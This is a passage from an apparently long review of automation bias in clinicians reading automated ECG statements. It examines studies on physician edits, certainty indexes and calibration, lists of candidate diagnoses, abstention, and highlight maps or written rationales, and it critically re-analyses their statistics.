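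Rosbach and colleagues call this moderate anchoring. But they note that a weight of about 0.5 is generally rational if the advice is independent and well intended, and that people usually give advice a weight of only 0.3. The experts therefore deferred about as much as was reasonable. To show bias, an experiment would have to find that people give advice the same weight even when they know it is worse than their own judgment.

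An ECG diagnosis usually has no such scale, because nothing lies halfway between atrial fibrillation and a normal rhythm with premature beats. Researchers could instead compare readers who see the statement first with readers who commit to a diagnosis before seeing it. If those who commit first did much better, that would support anchoring as an explanation, though they might also do better because committing first makes them search the whole tracing.

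### What physicians change in practice

In routine practice, physicians at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles left most automated ECG reports unchanged. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues, 2025) compared 159,630 automated reports with the final versions that 104 physicians signed there between 2011 and 2023. The physicians had modified 31.3% of the reports.

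A physician's change to an automated report doesn't prove that the software was wrong. Chiu and colleagues counted any difference in the text, so a change in wording would count the same as deleting a false diagnosis of a heart attack. No independent panel reread the ECGs, and some of the changes may have introduced errors. When a report was left unchanged, the physician may have read the whole tracing and agreed, misread it in the same way as the software, or barely looked. Only the last two are failures of over-reading, and only some of those failures are automation bias.

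Experience had no simple relationship with the modification rate:

| Physician's experience | Reports modified |
|---|---|
| Less than 15 years | 24.7% |
| 16 to 23 years | 41.5% |
| Over 36 years | 28.4% |

The rate at which physicians modified the automated reports rises and then falls with experience, and the longest-serving physicians modified reports only slightly more often than the least experienced. Chiu and colleagues nevertheless describe an increasing trend, and suggest that experienced physicians may scrutinise the software more or feel more confident in overriding it. Eight physicians accounted for half of the ECGs, so one person's editing habits could shift a whole group's rate. The comparison also does not adjust for the year of the reading. The overall rate fell from 42.2% in 2011–12 to 18.4% in 2023, so a group that did most of its reading in the early years would look more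 sceptical for that reason alone.

The fall in corrections over time also has two possible causes. The hospital installed newer versions of the software, which may have made fewer mistakes. But physicians who see fewer mistakes may also stop looking for them, which would produce the same decline. To separate the two causes, experts would have to reread a sample of unchanged reports from each period and count the missed errors.

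Physicians deleted terms related to ischaemia from the automated readings 7,290 times and added them only 869 times. We would see this pattern if they mainly checked what the machine had printed and seldom looked for what it had left out, but it could also arise if the software reported too many old heart attacks. The physicians added terms for abnormal rhythms more often than they deleted them (6,589 times against 4,971), so they were not merely deleting terms.

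Physicians must have removed "inferior infarct" from fewer than 32.0% of the automated reports that contained it, and "anterior infarct" from fewer than 44.6%. The study's abstract gives the impression that these percentages cover all such reports, but the counts behind them add up to the 49,889 modified reports. They therefore leave out every report that a physician signed unchanged with the phrase still in it.

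### Does distrust protect a reader?

Clinicians often say they don't trust the printout. Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2024) interviewed 23 NHS clinicians from emergency medicine, cardiology, anaesthesia, general practice and the first years of training. Most distrusted current automated statements, which one called "wildly inaccurate" and another "dangerous". Some had learned this distrust from their teachers. The paper quotes three who had been told to ignore the statements or not to rely on them, but it doesn't report how many others had been told the same.

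One of the three was a junior doctor whose medical school had taught students to calculate everything themselves. This doctor later reviewed an ECG with "STEMI" printed at the top, could not find the STEMI, and was "terrified". The doctor distrusted the machine but could not read ECGs well enough to be sure it was wrong. Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues report that other doctors with less training also did not feel experienced enough to ignore the statement. A few interviewees read the tracing themselves before comparing their findings with the machine's, which might protect them from its errors.

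The interviews lasted a median of 21 minutes and included no test of ECG reading, so we don't know whether distrust changes what people sign. The researchers also chose people who were available and willing to talk, so the sample can't show how common such distrust is in the NHS. A useful experiment would measure how much clinicians say they trust the machine, and then how often they follow its errors. Clinicians might distrust machines in general but still accept a particular printout labelled "STEMI" when a patient is waiting.

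Even if distrust protected readers from wrong statements, those who ignored every statement would also lose the help of the correct ones, as the nurses in the Australian hospital did when they set aside a correct "Acute MI".

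## Would showing the machine's certainty or several possible diagnoses help?

There is little evidence that showing clinicians how certain the software is helps them. The idea is sensible, because they could check the doubtful statements instead of trusting or ignoring them all. But in the main experiment on ECGs, readers were right less often when they saw a certainty index, although the published abstract reports the opposite. The Brno fellows did better when they were shown several possible diagnoses, but one of these was always correct.

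### An invented certainty index

*SPICED-ACS* (Knoery, Bond and colleagues, 2019) reports an online survey of 91 clinicians who regularly read ECGs. Ambulance staff were the largest group, followed by doctors from outside cardiology. The rest were cardiology doctors, cardiac nurses and nurse practitioners. Participants had qualified an average of 17 years earlier.

Each participant saw the same 36 ECGs in random order. Twelve showed a STEMI, 12 were normal, and 12 were borderline, with changes that fell short of the STEMI criteria. Every ECG came with the same case description, of a sweating 45-year-old man with sudden pain at the front of his chest. Participants said whether each ECG showed a STEMI and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

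Most of the ECGs carried the line "Computer certainty index for a STEMI is", followed by a percentage and a grade in words. A low index was 0 to 20%, a medium one 30 to 60% and a high one 80 to 100%. The researchers generated each percentage at random within the chosen range instead of having software calculate it. Knoery (2025) calls this a "simulated certainty index" in the doctoral thesis *Can novel technologies improve the accuracy of pre-hospital diagnosis*.

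Knoery and colleagues classed an index as incorrect if it was high on a normal ECG or low on a STEMI. They found no significant difference in readers' accuracy between correct and incorrect indexes. But this comparison pools false alarms with false reassurance, so it can't show how readers respond to a false alarm with a high index.

The abstract reports that showing an index raised the odds of a correct reading (odds ratio 1.063, p = 0.004). The counts in the paper point the other way:

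| Index shown | Readings | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 727 | 79% |
| Low | 815 | 81% |
| Medium | 906 | 75% |
| High | 814 | 65% |
| Any index | 2,535 | 74% |

Participants gave 2,442 correct answers, 1,868 of them with an index, so 574 of the 727 answers given without one were correct. The percentages for the three levels come from the paper's separate odds ratios, and the numbers of correct answers they imply also add up to 1,868.

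The figure of 1.063 seems to be a different ratio. An index accompanied 81.3% of the wrong readings and 76.5% of the correct ones, and dividing the first percentage by the second gives 1.063. Readings with an index were therefore more likely to be wrong. Among professional groups, the paper reports a significant benefit only for cardiology doctors, and that result may be reversed in the same way.

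This doesn't prove that the index did harm. The number of readings at each level is almost an exact multiple of 91, which suggests that every participant saw the same index on a given ECG: no index on 8 ECGs, low on 9, medium on 10 and high on 9. If so, the study compared accuracy on different ECGs, and accuracy would fall at the high level if those nine were harder to read. A better experiment would show the same ECG with different indexes to different readers.

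Knoery and colleagues suggest that a low index created doubt, so readers studied the ECG for longer. They didn't measure reading time, and their wording fits this explanation poorly. An index of 10% for a STEMI on a normal ECG indicates with confidence that there is no STEMI, and the researchers classed it as correct. A medium index indicates more doubt, yet readers did worse with one than with no index. Showing an index did not significantly change readers' confidence in their answers (p = 0.528).

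### What "80% certain" should mean

Automated ECG readings already include hedges such as "possible", "probable" and "consider", but Knoery and colleagues say their effect on readers is unknown. In Southern and Arnsten's trial, the false statement included "consider" and still made residents more willing to recommend urgent treatment, although "ACUTE MI" followed the statement. Goebel proposes replacing yes-or-no STEMI statements with tiers of low, intermediate and high probability.

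A percentage is more precise than a word, but it is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the software is right. For example, about 80% of statements marked 80% should be correct. Researchers can check this by comparing 1,000 of these statements with a trusted diagnosis. If only 600 are correct, the software is overconfident at that level. A neural network's score of 0.80 isn't necessarily calibrated.

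Good calibration alone doesn't make software useful. If 2% of a clinic's patients have a disease, a program that printed "2%" for everyone would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help the clinician work out which patients have it.

A certainty figure that is right in one clinic can also be badly wrong in another. Suppose a program detects a disease with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and two clinics each use it on 1,000 patients.

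| | 2% have the disease | 20% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Correct positive statements | 18 | 180 |
| False positive statements | 49 | 40 |
| Share of positive statements that are correct | 27% | 82% |

If the manufacturer calibrated the program in the second clinic, it would print "82% certain" in the first, where about three-quarters of its positive statements would be false. The software could correct for this if it knew how common the disease was locally:

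local odds = printed odds × (local odds of disease ÷ original odds of disease)

A certainty of 82% corresponds to odds of 4.5. The odds of disease are 0.25 in the second clinic and about 0.02 in the first, so the corrected odds are about 0.37, or 27%. This correction works only if sensitivity and specificity are the same in both clinics. They may differ, since the STEMI criteria gave very different results in different groups of patients.

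Some clinicians already judge for themselves how certain a reading is. In the interviews reported in *Physicians' perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice*, one physician said of the software's normal readings, "If it says it's normal, it is likely normal." That rule is reasonable where few patients are ill, but more dangerous for patients with crushing chest pain.

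Calibration also depends on who decides the correct diagnosis. In *Reliability of single-lead electrocardiogram interpretation to detect atrial fibrillation*, one cardiologist diagnosed atrial fibrillation in 72 of 190 people (38%) and another in 50 (26%). Software whose probabilities matched the first cardiologist's diagnoses would look overconfident when checked against the second's. Both cardiologists read 30-second recordings from a single lead, and cardiologists might disagree less over a twelve-lead ECG.

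### A printed probability in emergency departments

Researchers have tested one tool that prints a numerical probability on the ECG, and they measured what happened to patients. The Acute Cardiac Ischemia Time-Insensitive Predictive Instrument (ACI-TIPI) combines the software's analysis of the tracing with the patient's age, sex and chest or arm pain to calculate the probability, from 0 to 100%, that the patient has acute ischaemia.

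*Use of the acute cardiac ischemia time-insensitive predictive instrument (ACI-TIPI)* (1998) reports a controlled trial with 10,689 patients in ten American emergency departments. The clearest change was in the decisions of unsupervised residents. When the printout showed the probability of acute cardiac ischemia, they sent 56% of patients home instead of 45%, and admitted 10% to coronary care instead of 14%. In hospitals with plenty of monitored beds, appropriate admission of patients with a heart attack or unstable angina stayed at 96%.

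So a printed probability can help less experienced doctors avoid unnecessary admissions. But the trial doesn't show that it protects them from a wrong automated statement, because the researchers compared decisions with and without the probability regardless of whether the software had misread the ECG. The instrument also uses symptoms, which an ordinary ECG program may ignore, so some of the benefit may come from better information rather than from showing uncertainty.

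A later trial found no significant benefit. Westfall, Van Vorst and colleagues (2006), in *Triage and Diagnosis of Chest Pain in Rural Hospitals*, studied 1,861 patients in rural Colorado, where each hospital switched the probability on and off in alternate months. Doctors diagnosed heart attacks with 89.0% accuracy when it was on and 86.8% when it was off (p = 0.15). The doctors may have had less room to improve, and some never saw the probability because the machine printed it on a second sheet and staff could bypass it.

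False diagnoses of a heart attack fell from 13.2% of patients to 9.7%, but missed heart attacks rose from none to 1.3%, or about 11 patients. Westfall and colleagues report that no change was statistically significant. However, in a simple comparison that ignores differences between hospitals, a split of 11 to none would occur by chance less than once in 1,000. A low displayed probability might have reassured some of the doctors who missed heart attacks, but the records don't show whether they used it.

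The instrument also seems to have been poorly calibrated for these hospitals. Its average probability score should roughly equal the percentage of patients who turn out to have acute ischaemia. In the months when the probability was not printed, the average score was 28.0 and 13.8% of patients had ischaemia. In the months when it was printed, the figures were 24.6 and 11.7%. The scores were about twice as high as they should have been, although incomplete records for patients who moved to city hospitals make the true percentage uncertain.

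### Confident and wrong

A high certainty score is most dangerous when the software mistakes something on the tracing for clear evidence of a diagnosis. If a patient's tremor and premature beats look like atrial fibrillation, the software might print "atrial fibrillation, 97%". That score gives a reader who would otherwise have searched for P waves a reason not to look.

Better calibration reduces this danger but can't remove it. Perfectly calibrated software that marked 900 statements "95%" and 100 statements "55%" would make 45 errors in each group. A reader who rechecked only the doubtful statements could find half the errors by rereading a tenth of the ECGs. The other 45 errors would be marked "95%", just like 855 correct statements.

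*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) reports an experiment on breast cancer diagnosis, not ECGs. When the AI's confidence was low, participants agreed with it less often and took longer over a diagnosis, which suggests they were being more careful, but their accuracy did not change significantly. When its confidence was high, their performance fell slightly (p = 0.020).

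*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) tested five medical experts on images of blood cells, including cases in which the AI was wrong but its uncertainty score was low. The experts saw the uncertainty scores and still agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. There is no comparable figure for experts working without them, so it is unclear whether the scores prevented any errors.

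### Four diagnoses instead of one

A printout could also list the alternatives. For the patient with the tremor, it might read "atrial fibrillation or sinus rhythm with premature beats", so the reader would know what to look for. Novotny and colleagues tested a version of this in the third phase of the Brno experiment, when they gave the fellows four proposed diagnoses for each of the same 100 ECGs and asked them to select the correct one.

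Compared with the reference condition (apparently a single wrong diagnosis proposed), the odds of a correct reading were 1.40 times as high with no proposed diagnosis, 4.43 times as high with four, and 10.87 times as high with a single correct one. The odds with four proposed diagnoses were therefore about 3.2 times as high as with none.

The researchers conclude that showing several possible diagnoses counters anchoring, because a single proposal fixes the reader's attention on one answer while several encourage deliberate comparison. They also point out that fellows' confidence matched their accuracy best when they saw four proposals, but this was true only of the cardiology fellows. Their correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.21 without proposals to 0.23 with four, while the other fellows' fell from 0.21 to 0.18.

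The test format alone could explain the improvement, even if anchoring did not change. Choosing a diagnosis from a list is easier than naming one, and a random guess is right a quarter of the time. The list also supplied the complete wording, so fellows who knew the essential diagnosis could no longer lose marks for omitting minor details.

We can roughly estimate how much this could matter by assuming that fellows chose correctly whenever they could have named at least the essential diagnosis without help, and otherwise guessed at random.

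| | Cardiology fellows | Other fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct with no proposal | 49% | 36% |
| Fully or almost correct with no proposal | 70% | 55% |
| Expected with four proposals if the rest guess | 78% | 66% |
| Estimated from the odds ratio for four proposals | 75% | 64% |

The last row comes from applying the factor of 3.2 to the unaided accuracies and could be several points off. Even so, recognition and guessing alone would produce about as much improvement as the experiment found.

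This phase also always came last, after the fellows had seen every tracing twice, once with a proposed diagnosis that was correct half the time. Novotny and colleagues acknowledge that some "self-training" is possible, though the fellows received no feedback and had four weeks between phases.

A larger problem in practice is that real software can't guarantee that its list includes the correct diagnosis. If a blocked artery causes too little ST elevation to meet the STEMI criteria, a program that applies those criteria might list "normal ECG", "early repolarisation" and two other harmless diagnoses. The reader could feel more thorough after comparing the four and still miss the heart attack. Novotny and colleagues acknowledge that always including the correct diagnosis may be unrealistic, but they didn't test lists that omitted it.

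A list is also not necessarily better than a single diagnosis when the software is accurate. With a single proposal, cardiology fellows read 84.9% of ECGs fully correctly when it was right and 41.7% when it was wrong. The estimate for four proposals is 75%, so a single proposal would give better results on average if the machine were right on more than about 77% of ECGs. For the other fellows, the figures were 86.4% and 27.4% with a single proposal, and the estimate for four is 64%, which puts the threshold at about 62%. Both thresholds depend on the uncertain estimates for four proposals and assume that fellows would respond to each statement as they did in Brno.

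Ranking the list would show the reader which diagnosis the software rates most likely, which the Brno list apparently did not. Novotny and colleagues suggest that future systems add a likelihood score to each proposed diagnosis. Readers might then anchor on the first entry, and only an experiment with a wrong diagnosis at the top could show how often. Ranking also suits some problems better than others. Atrial fibrillation and sinus rhythm are competing explanations of the same beats, but a patient can have a heart attack and a conduction fault together, and neither should lower the other's rank.

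### When the machine declines to answer

Software can also abstain, printing no diagnosis when it is too uncertain. If the imaginary program above withheld its 100 statements marked "55%", its error rate would fall from 9% to 5%. The reader would have to interpret those 100 ECGs without help, and they are probably among the hardest.

Whether withholding uncertain statements helps depends on the reader. The break-even share of correct statements was about 36% for Tsai and colleagues' residents and 65% for the British paramedics. If statements that are right 55% of the time were withheld, the residents would lose some correct readings and the paramedics would gain a few. But these thresholds give every error equal weight, so a hospital might reasonably withhold a doubtful "normal" even if that lowered average accuracy.

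Existing machines already decline to interpret poor recordings. Iftikhar and colleagues mention that some of the missed STEMIs were printed with "data quality prohibits interpretation". An ambulance crew should respond to that message by repeating the recording or asking someone else to read it. If they assume it means there is nothing to warn about, the message does the same harm as a false "normal".

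No ECG study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how clinicians respond to wrong statements shown with a certainty index, ranked alternatives or an "unable to interpret" option. Most recent studies address other questions. For example, *Human vs Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Coronary Occlusions in ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction* compares an AI's errors with those of three cardiologists, but does not test cardiologists using the AI. *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department* describes a more realistic trial on alternating days, designed to measure diagnostic performance and the process of care.

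*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 experiment, comes closer to testing lists of diagnoses, though it did not concern ECGs. Physicians with an AI assistant more often had the correct diagnosis among their top three, but the improvement in their first choice was too uncertain to establish a benefit. Physicians also seemed to adopt the assistant's wrong suggestions when they could see them. However, unaided physicians sometimes made the same errors, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

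## Would showing the machine's reasons help?

Showing the machine's reasons might help a reader catch a wrong automated statement, but it might also make the statement more convincing. Experiments on ECGs haven't established which effect is larger. In an Italian experiment, readers rated wrong reasons about as highly as correct ones. The result probably depends largely on the kind of reason, because some kinds are far easier to check against the tracing.

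### What an explanation could look like

A machine might label an ECG "atrial fibrillation" when the patient has a normal rhythm, a few premature beats and a tremor. The printout could justify this label in at least five ways.

| Kind of explanation | What the printout might show | What the reader could check |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and measurements | "Intervals 0.62 to 0.98 seconds, no consistent P wave found" | Whether the measurements are right |
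| Highlighted leads or waves | Shading over the stretch before each QRS complex | Whether anything in the shaded stretch supports the diagnosis |
| Similar past cases | Three older ECGs with confirmed atrial fibrillation | Whether they really resemble this one |
| Written rationale | "The rhythm is irregular and P waves are absent" | Whether each claim is true |
| What-if tracing | The same ECG redrawn with clear P waves, which the software would call normal | Whether the difference is real or due to the tremor |

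A conventional program applies fixed criteria, so a printout that listed them would show its actual reasons. If the printout also marked where the program had placed the start and end of each wave, a reader could see some errors almost at once. For the 80-year-old with the falsely long QT interval, the mark for the end of the T wave would probably have been in the wrong place.

Showing measurements could also make some "normal" statements less reassuring. Suppose the ST segment is raised by 0.8 millimetres in a lead where the STEMI criteria require 1 millimetre. If the printout showed both numbers, the reader would know that the ECG had only just missed the threshold.

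A neural network has no written criteria, so developers have to reconstruct its reasons after it produces a score. The reconstruction can be wrong even when the diagnosis is right. If a separate language model writes the rationale, its argument for the diagnosis may have little to do with how the network reached it.

### How software computes a highlight map

The simplest method removes part of the ECG and measures how much the network's score changes. Powerful Medical's *ECGxplain™* (2025) describes this for the company's own product, which gives each lead an influence score:

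influence of a lead = score with all twelve leads − score without that lead

If the score for a heart attack is 0.97 with all the leads and 0.60 without one of the chest leads, that lead's influence is 0.37. If removing a limb lead lowers the score only to 0.96, the limb lead's influence is 0.01.

An informative lead can still get a low influence score. The voltage in limb lead III always equals lead II minus lead I, so removing lead III loses no information. A high score can also mislead, because the network may never have been trained on ECGs with a missing lead, and part of the change in its output may be a response to the unfamiliar input.

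A saliency map gives finer detail. The software calculates how much a slight change in voltage at each point on the tracing would change the score, then shades the points with the largest effect.

Grad-CAM, another common method, uses the network's internal pattern detectors. Each detector produces a row of numbers that shows how strongly its pattern appears at each moment. The software gives each detector a weight, which is the average amount by which the score rises when that detector becomes more active. It then adds up the weighted activity at each moment and replaces any negative total with zero:

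highlight at time *t* = the larger of 0 and the sum of (weight × activity at time *t*) over all detectors

Suppose one detector responds to jitter and has a weight of 2 for atrial fibrillation, and another responds to smooth bumps and has a weight of −1. Where the tremor is strong, their activities might be 0.6 and 0.2, for a total of 1.0, and the software shades that stretch darkly. Where the tremor pauses and a P wave is visible, the activities might be 0.1 and 0.5, for a total of −0.3. The software sets negative totals to zero, so it leaves the P wave unshaded. The map therefore highlights the jitter but not the P wave, which is the best evidence against the diagnosis.

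Even a perfect map would show only what influenced the score. In a patient who does have atrial fibrillation, the network might rely on the same stretch before each QRS complex and produce much the same shading. The map usefully shows the reader where to look, but the reader still has to decide whether the flat or jittery line there hides a P wave.

A false "normal" is even harder to explain, because there may be nothing to highlight. Powerful Medical writes in one place that its feature provides a heat map "for every positive case". If it provides one only for those cases, a clinician gets no map when the network misses a blocked artery.

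### Maps that disagree with each other

Different explanation methods can give different explanations for the same diagnosis. Krishna, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the black box*, trained a network to detect heart attacks on 29,001 ECGs from emergency patients with chest pain. They then applied Grad-CAM, a saliency map and a third method that smooths out noise. All three highlighted clinically relevant regions, but the regions differed on the same ECG. A clinician who saw only one of the maps couldn't tell that the others differed.

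*Signal or noise* (Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test, raises more serious doubts. It compared 12 explanation methods on 873,710 ECGs from nine diagnostic classes, with each ECG reduced to an average beat. The maps were unstable between variants of the network and depended only partly on what the network had learned. If a map looks similar after someone scrambles the network's learned numbers, it can't be a good account of the network's reasoning and may mostly trace the shape of the ECG. Arends and colleagues advise caution and suggest that carefully validated methods, models that are interpretable from the start, or what-if explanations may serve clinicians better.

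The abstract *Generative counterfactual framework for explainable artificial intelligence-ECG predictions* (2026) notes that highlighting marks important segments but doesn't show how changing the waveform would alter the model's output. The method it describes simulates such changes to create what-if tracings and tests how the model responds to them. A reader could see that taller P waves would have changed "atrial fibrillation" to "normal", but this wouldn't establish whether the patient has P waves.

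Experts may mark the waves that ought to matter while the network relies on others. A map that accurately showed what the network relied on would then agree poorly with the experts, so agreement with experts does not measure a map's accuracy. On 20 ECGs that experts had annotated, standard twelve-lead maps scored 0.47 for overlap with the experts' markings, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means a perfect match. The mismatch could come from either the maps or the network.

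### What ECG readers did with written reasons

*Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment most relevant to wrong statements. In Siena, 44 cardiology residents and specialists read 20 ECGs with brief case descriptions. A simulated AI proposed a diagnosis for each ECG, and 70% of its proposals were correct. A cardiologist wrote a reason for each proposal and made 40% of the reasons incorrect or not fully relevant. The readers saw these reasons and believed that the AI had generated them.

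One group of 21 readers diagnosed each ECG alone, revised their answer after seeing the AI's diagnosis, and could revise it again after seeing the reason.

| Correct diagnoses | Alone | With the AI's diagnosis | With the reason as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced readers | 45% | 63% | 67% |
| More experienced readers | 66% | 68% | 69% |

The AI's reasons raised accuracy by 4 points among the less experienced readers and by 1 point among the others. In the second group, who saw the AI's diagnosis from the start, adding the reasons changed accuracy by no more than a point. The effect across both groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.081).

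These small changes in accuracy are the net result of two larger effects that partly cancelled out. Cabitza and colleagues looked separately at cases in which the reader and the AI initially disagreed and one of them was right. In the group that read each ECG alone first, once readers had seen the AI's reason, those who had been wrong switched to its correct diagnosis significantly more often, but those who had been right also switched to a wrong one significantly more often. The researchers use the term "white-box paradox" for explanations that bring no benefit or do harm.

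The reasons may not have caused all of these changes, for better or worse. Readers always saw the reasons last, which gave them another chance to change their minds, and some might have switched to the AI's diagnosis even without a reason. A control group that looked at the ECG again without being given a reason would have shown how many.

*Painting the Black Box White* (2023), a companion paper on the same 44 readers, reports how they rated the machine's reasons on clarity, appropriateness and usefulness. They did not rate correct reasons significantly higher than wrong ones (p = 0.791). Less experienced readers gave higher ratings than experienced ones. Readers who rated the reasons highly also tended to change their diagnoses more often after seeing the reasons.

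None of the five simple ECGs had a wrong reason, compared with four of the nine of medium difficulty and four of the six difficult ones. This makes the experiment a harsh test, because readers had to judge the wrong reasons on tracings they were less able to read. It may still be realistic, since software probably makes more of its mistakes on difficult ECGs.

Readers changed their diagnosis after seeing the reason significantly more often when the AI's diagnosis and its reason were both correct than with any other combination. They may have responded to the quality of a reason better than their ratings suggest. Or the AI may have been right about ECGs that many of them had misread, which would have left more diagnoses to change.

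A wrong reason can be hard to spot. On one of the study's screens, the AI's diagnosis was "atrial fibrillation", and the reason was the "absence of P waves and irregularities in the frequency of the QRS complexes". These are the textbook criteria for atrial fibrillation, so software that misread the ECG of the patient with the tremor could print the same words. To a reader who already couldn't find the P waves, the printed reason would seem to confirm that there were none.

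### Marked segments and the reader's gaze

Highlighting the relevant segments of an ECG can change where physicians look without improving their diagnosis. In *Tell Me or Show Me*, Grundgeiger, Kutter and colleagues (2025) tracked the eye movements of 23 physicians at a German university hospital. Each physician read nine ECGs: three without support, three with the relevant segments highlighted but no diagnosis, and three with a written diagnosis but no highlighting. The researchers told them the support came from a very good but imperfect algorithm.

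| | ECG only | Marked segments | Written diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | 56% | 66% | 80% |
| Share of viewing time on relevant segments | 31% | 50% | 32% |

The written diagnosis improved accuracy significantly, but the marks did not (p = 0.678). With only three ECGs per condition and 21 physicians in the accuracy analysis, the study could easily have missed a real 10-point benefit from the marks. The marks did make physicians spend far longer on the right parts of the tracing. But time spent there did not correlate with accuracy in any condition, which suggests that finding the relevant segment and understanding it are different skills.

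Physicians gave better answers with a written diagnosis than without support, but they looked at the relevant segments no more. They may have been checking the diagnosis efficiently or just accepting it. The written diagnosis was always correct and the physicians scored below 100%, so they did not all accept it.

Several physicians found the marks distracting and hard to ignore. The marks also lowered the physicians' ratings of their own autonomy, from 3.48 out of 5 without support to 2.89. Fourteen of the 23 preferred the written diagnosis. All the support was correct, so the study didn't test what happens when software marks the wrong segment. If readers spend half their viewing time on the marks wherever they are, a wrong one could draw attention away from the wave that matters.

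Bauer (2025), in *Effects of AI and Explainable AI in Myocardial Infarction Detection*, registered a planned experiment in which about 130 physicians and medical students would diagnose ECGs without help and then with an AI. Half would see only the AI's probability of a heart attack, and half would also see a Grad-CAM map highlighting parts of the ECG. Data collection was due to run from October to December 2025. The registry entry, last updated that October, lists no results.

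One of Bauer's main outcomes is how closely a participant's estimate matches the AI's probability. Closer agreement is good when the AI is right and harmful when it is wrong, so this measure will mean little unless Bauer reports these cases separately. The public entry doesn't state how many of the AI's predictions will be wrong.

Doctors who have reviewed highlight maps have not been enthusiastic. When researchers asked medical doctors to assess Grad-CAM maps from a network that predicts a patient's sex from an ECG, they concluded that the maps gave no meaningful information in that setting. According to the review *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence*, clinicians find such maps "somewhat helpful", mainly as reassurance, and rarely change a patient's management because of them. That reassurance is welcome only when the software's reading is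 right. *From signal to bedside* (Bhardwaj, Vasudev and Jayaraman, 2026) describes the connection between explaining ECG software and earning clinicians' trust as a "missing link".

### Indirect evidence from chest X-rays

Trials on other tests can only suggest what might happen with ECGs, but some are much larger. In 2022, 220 American physicians each read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice, which was correct on six and wrong on two. About half the physicians saw a "local" explanation, a box around the part of the image that supported the advice. The others saw a "global" one, a typical image of the suggested disease for comparison.

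| Diagnostic accuracy | Local explanation | Global explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Advice correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Advice wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Boxes helped significantly more than typical images when the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the difference was not significant, but the researchers warn that they may have had too few of these cases to detect a difference. Every physician saw an explanation, so the trial can't show whether either kind was better than none.

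The physicians also accepted advice with a box more quickly, whether it was right or wrong. But the type of explanation didn't significantly affect how useful they found the advice or how confident they felt. Asking clinicians which display they find helpful may therefore reveal little about how each one influences them.

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* provides the comparison that this trial lacks. It randomly assigned radiologists looking for lung lesions to see either an AI score alone or the same score with a heat map, and those who saw the map performed better. Heat maps may suit this task better than many ECG diagnoses, because a lung lesion is in one place and a radiologist can check the shaded area for it. Atrial fibrillation is a pattern across the whole recording that includes the absence of a wave.

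### Indirect evidence from skin images

A study of skin images shows most clearly how a persuasive explanation can help and harm at the same time. The preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), compared an AI's prediction and confidence alone with the same information plus a Grad-CAM map, similar images or a rationale written by a language model. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* gives the study's publication date in *Nature Medicine* as 4 August 2026.

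In the larger of their two experiments, 623 people without medical training tried to tell melanoma from harmless moles. The AI was right on 10 of the 12 images each person saw.

| Change in accuracy | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Highlight map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | +5.5 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | +6.3 points |
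| Written rationale | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

Each kind of explanation that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. Compared with the prediction alone, a written rationale raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. By these figures, the rationale improves average accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. This AI was right 83% of the time, so the rationale improved average accuracy even though it made people more likely to follow the AI's mistakes.

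This is partly because of how the software produced the explanations. The similar images always had the same label as the AI's prediction, so a wrong prediction came with examples of the wrong disease. The language model wrote its rationale for a diagnosis that another model had already made. When that diagnosis was wrong, the rationale seldom cited signs that weren't there, but it often relied on features that were only partly present or unclear.

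In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians identified skin diseases from photographs. Zewe, in the MIT news article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best when shown only the AI's prediction and that they caught its mistakes, but both claims need qualifying.

Physicians' accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 points with a written rationale. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.268), and its confidence interval runs from 20.7 points worse with the rationale to 4.4 points better. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports the same two figures for the published version and the same lack of significance.

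The evidence that physicians resisted wrong predictions is weaker than it looks. Without the AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could fall very little. A physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would score the same before and after. Each physician saw an average of 2.5 wrong predictions, or roughly 95 in total for each kind of explanation. If they were right on 11.5% of these unaided, each comparison rests on about 11 correct answers that the AI could have changed to wrong ones.

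Written rationales did make physicians' confidence match their accuracy much better (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without any AI), and Xu and colleagues report that this benefit persisted when the AI was wrong. If the same happened with ECGs, a reader's doubts would be a better guide to when to ask a colleague than they were in Brno.

### Indirect evidence from language models in radiology

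Radiologists in one trial did best with a longer, step-by-step rationale from GPT-4. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases with scans. One group had no help from GPT-4, and the other three each had its output in a different format.

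| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no help |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 5.0 points (p = 0.150) |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a reason | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points (p = 0.446) |
| Step-by-step rationale | 80% | 12.2 points (p = 0.001) |

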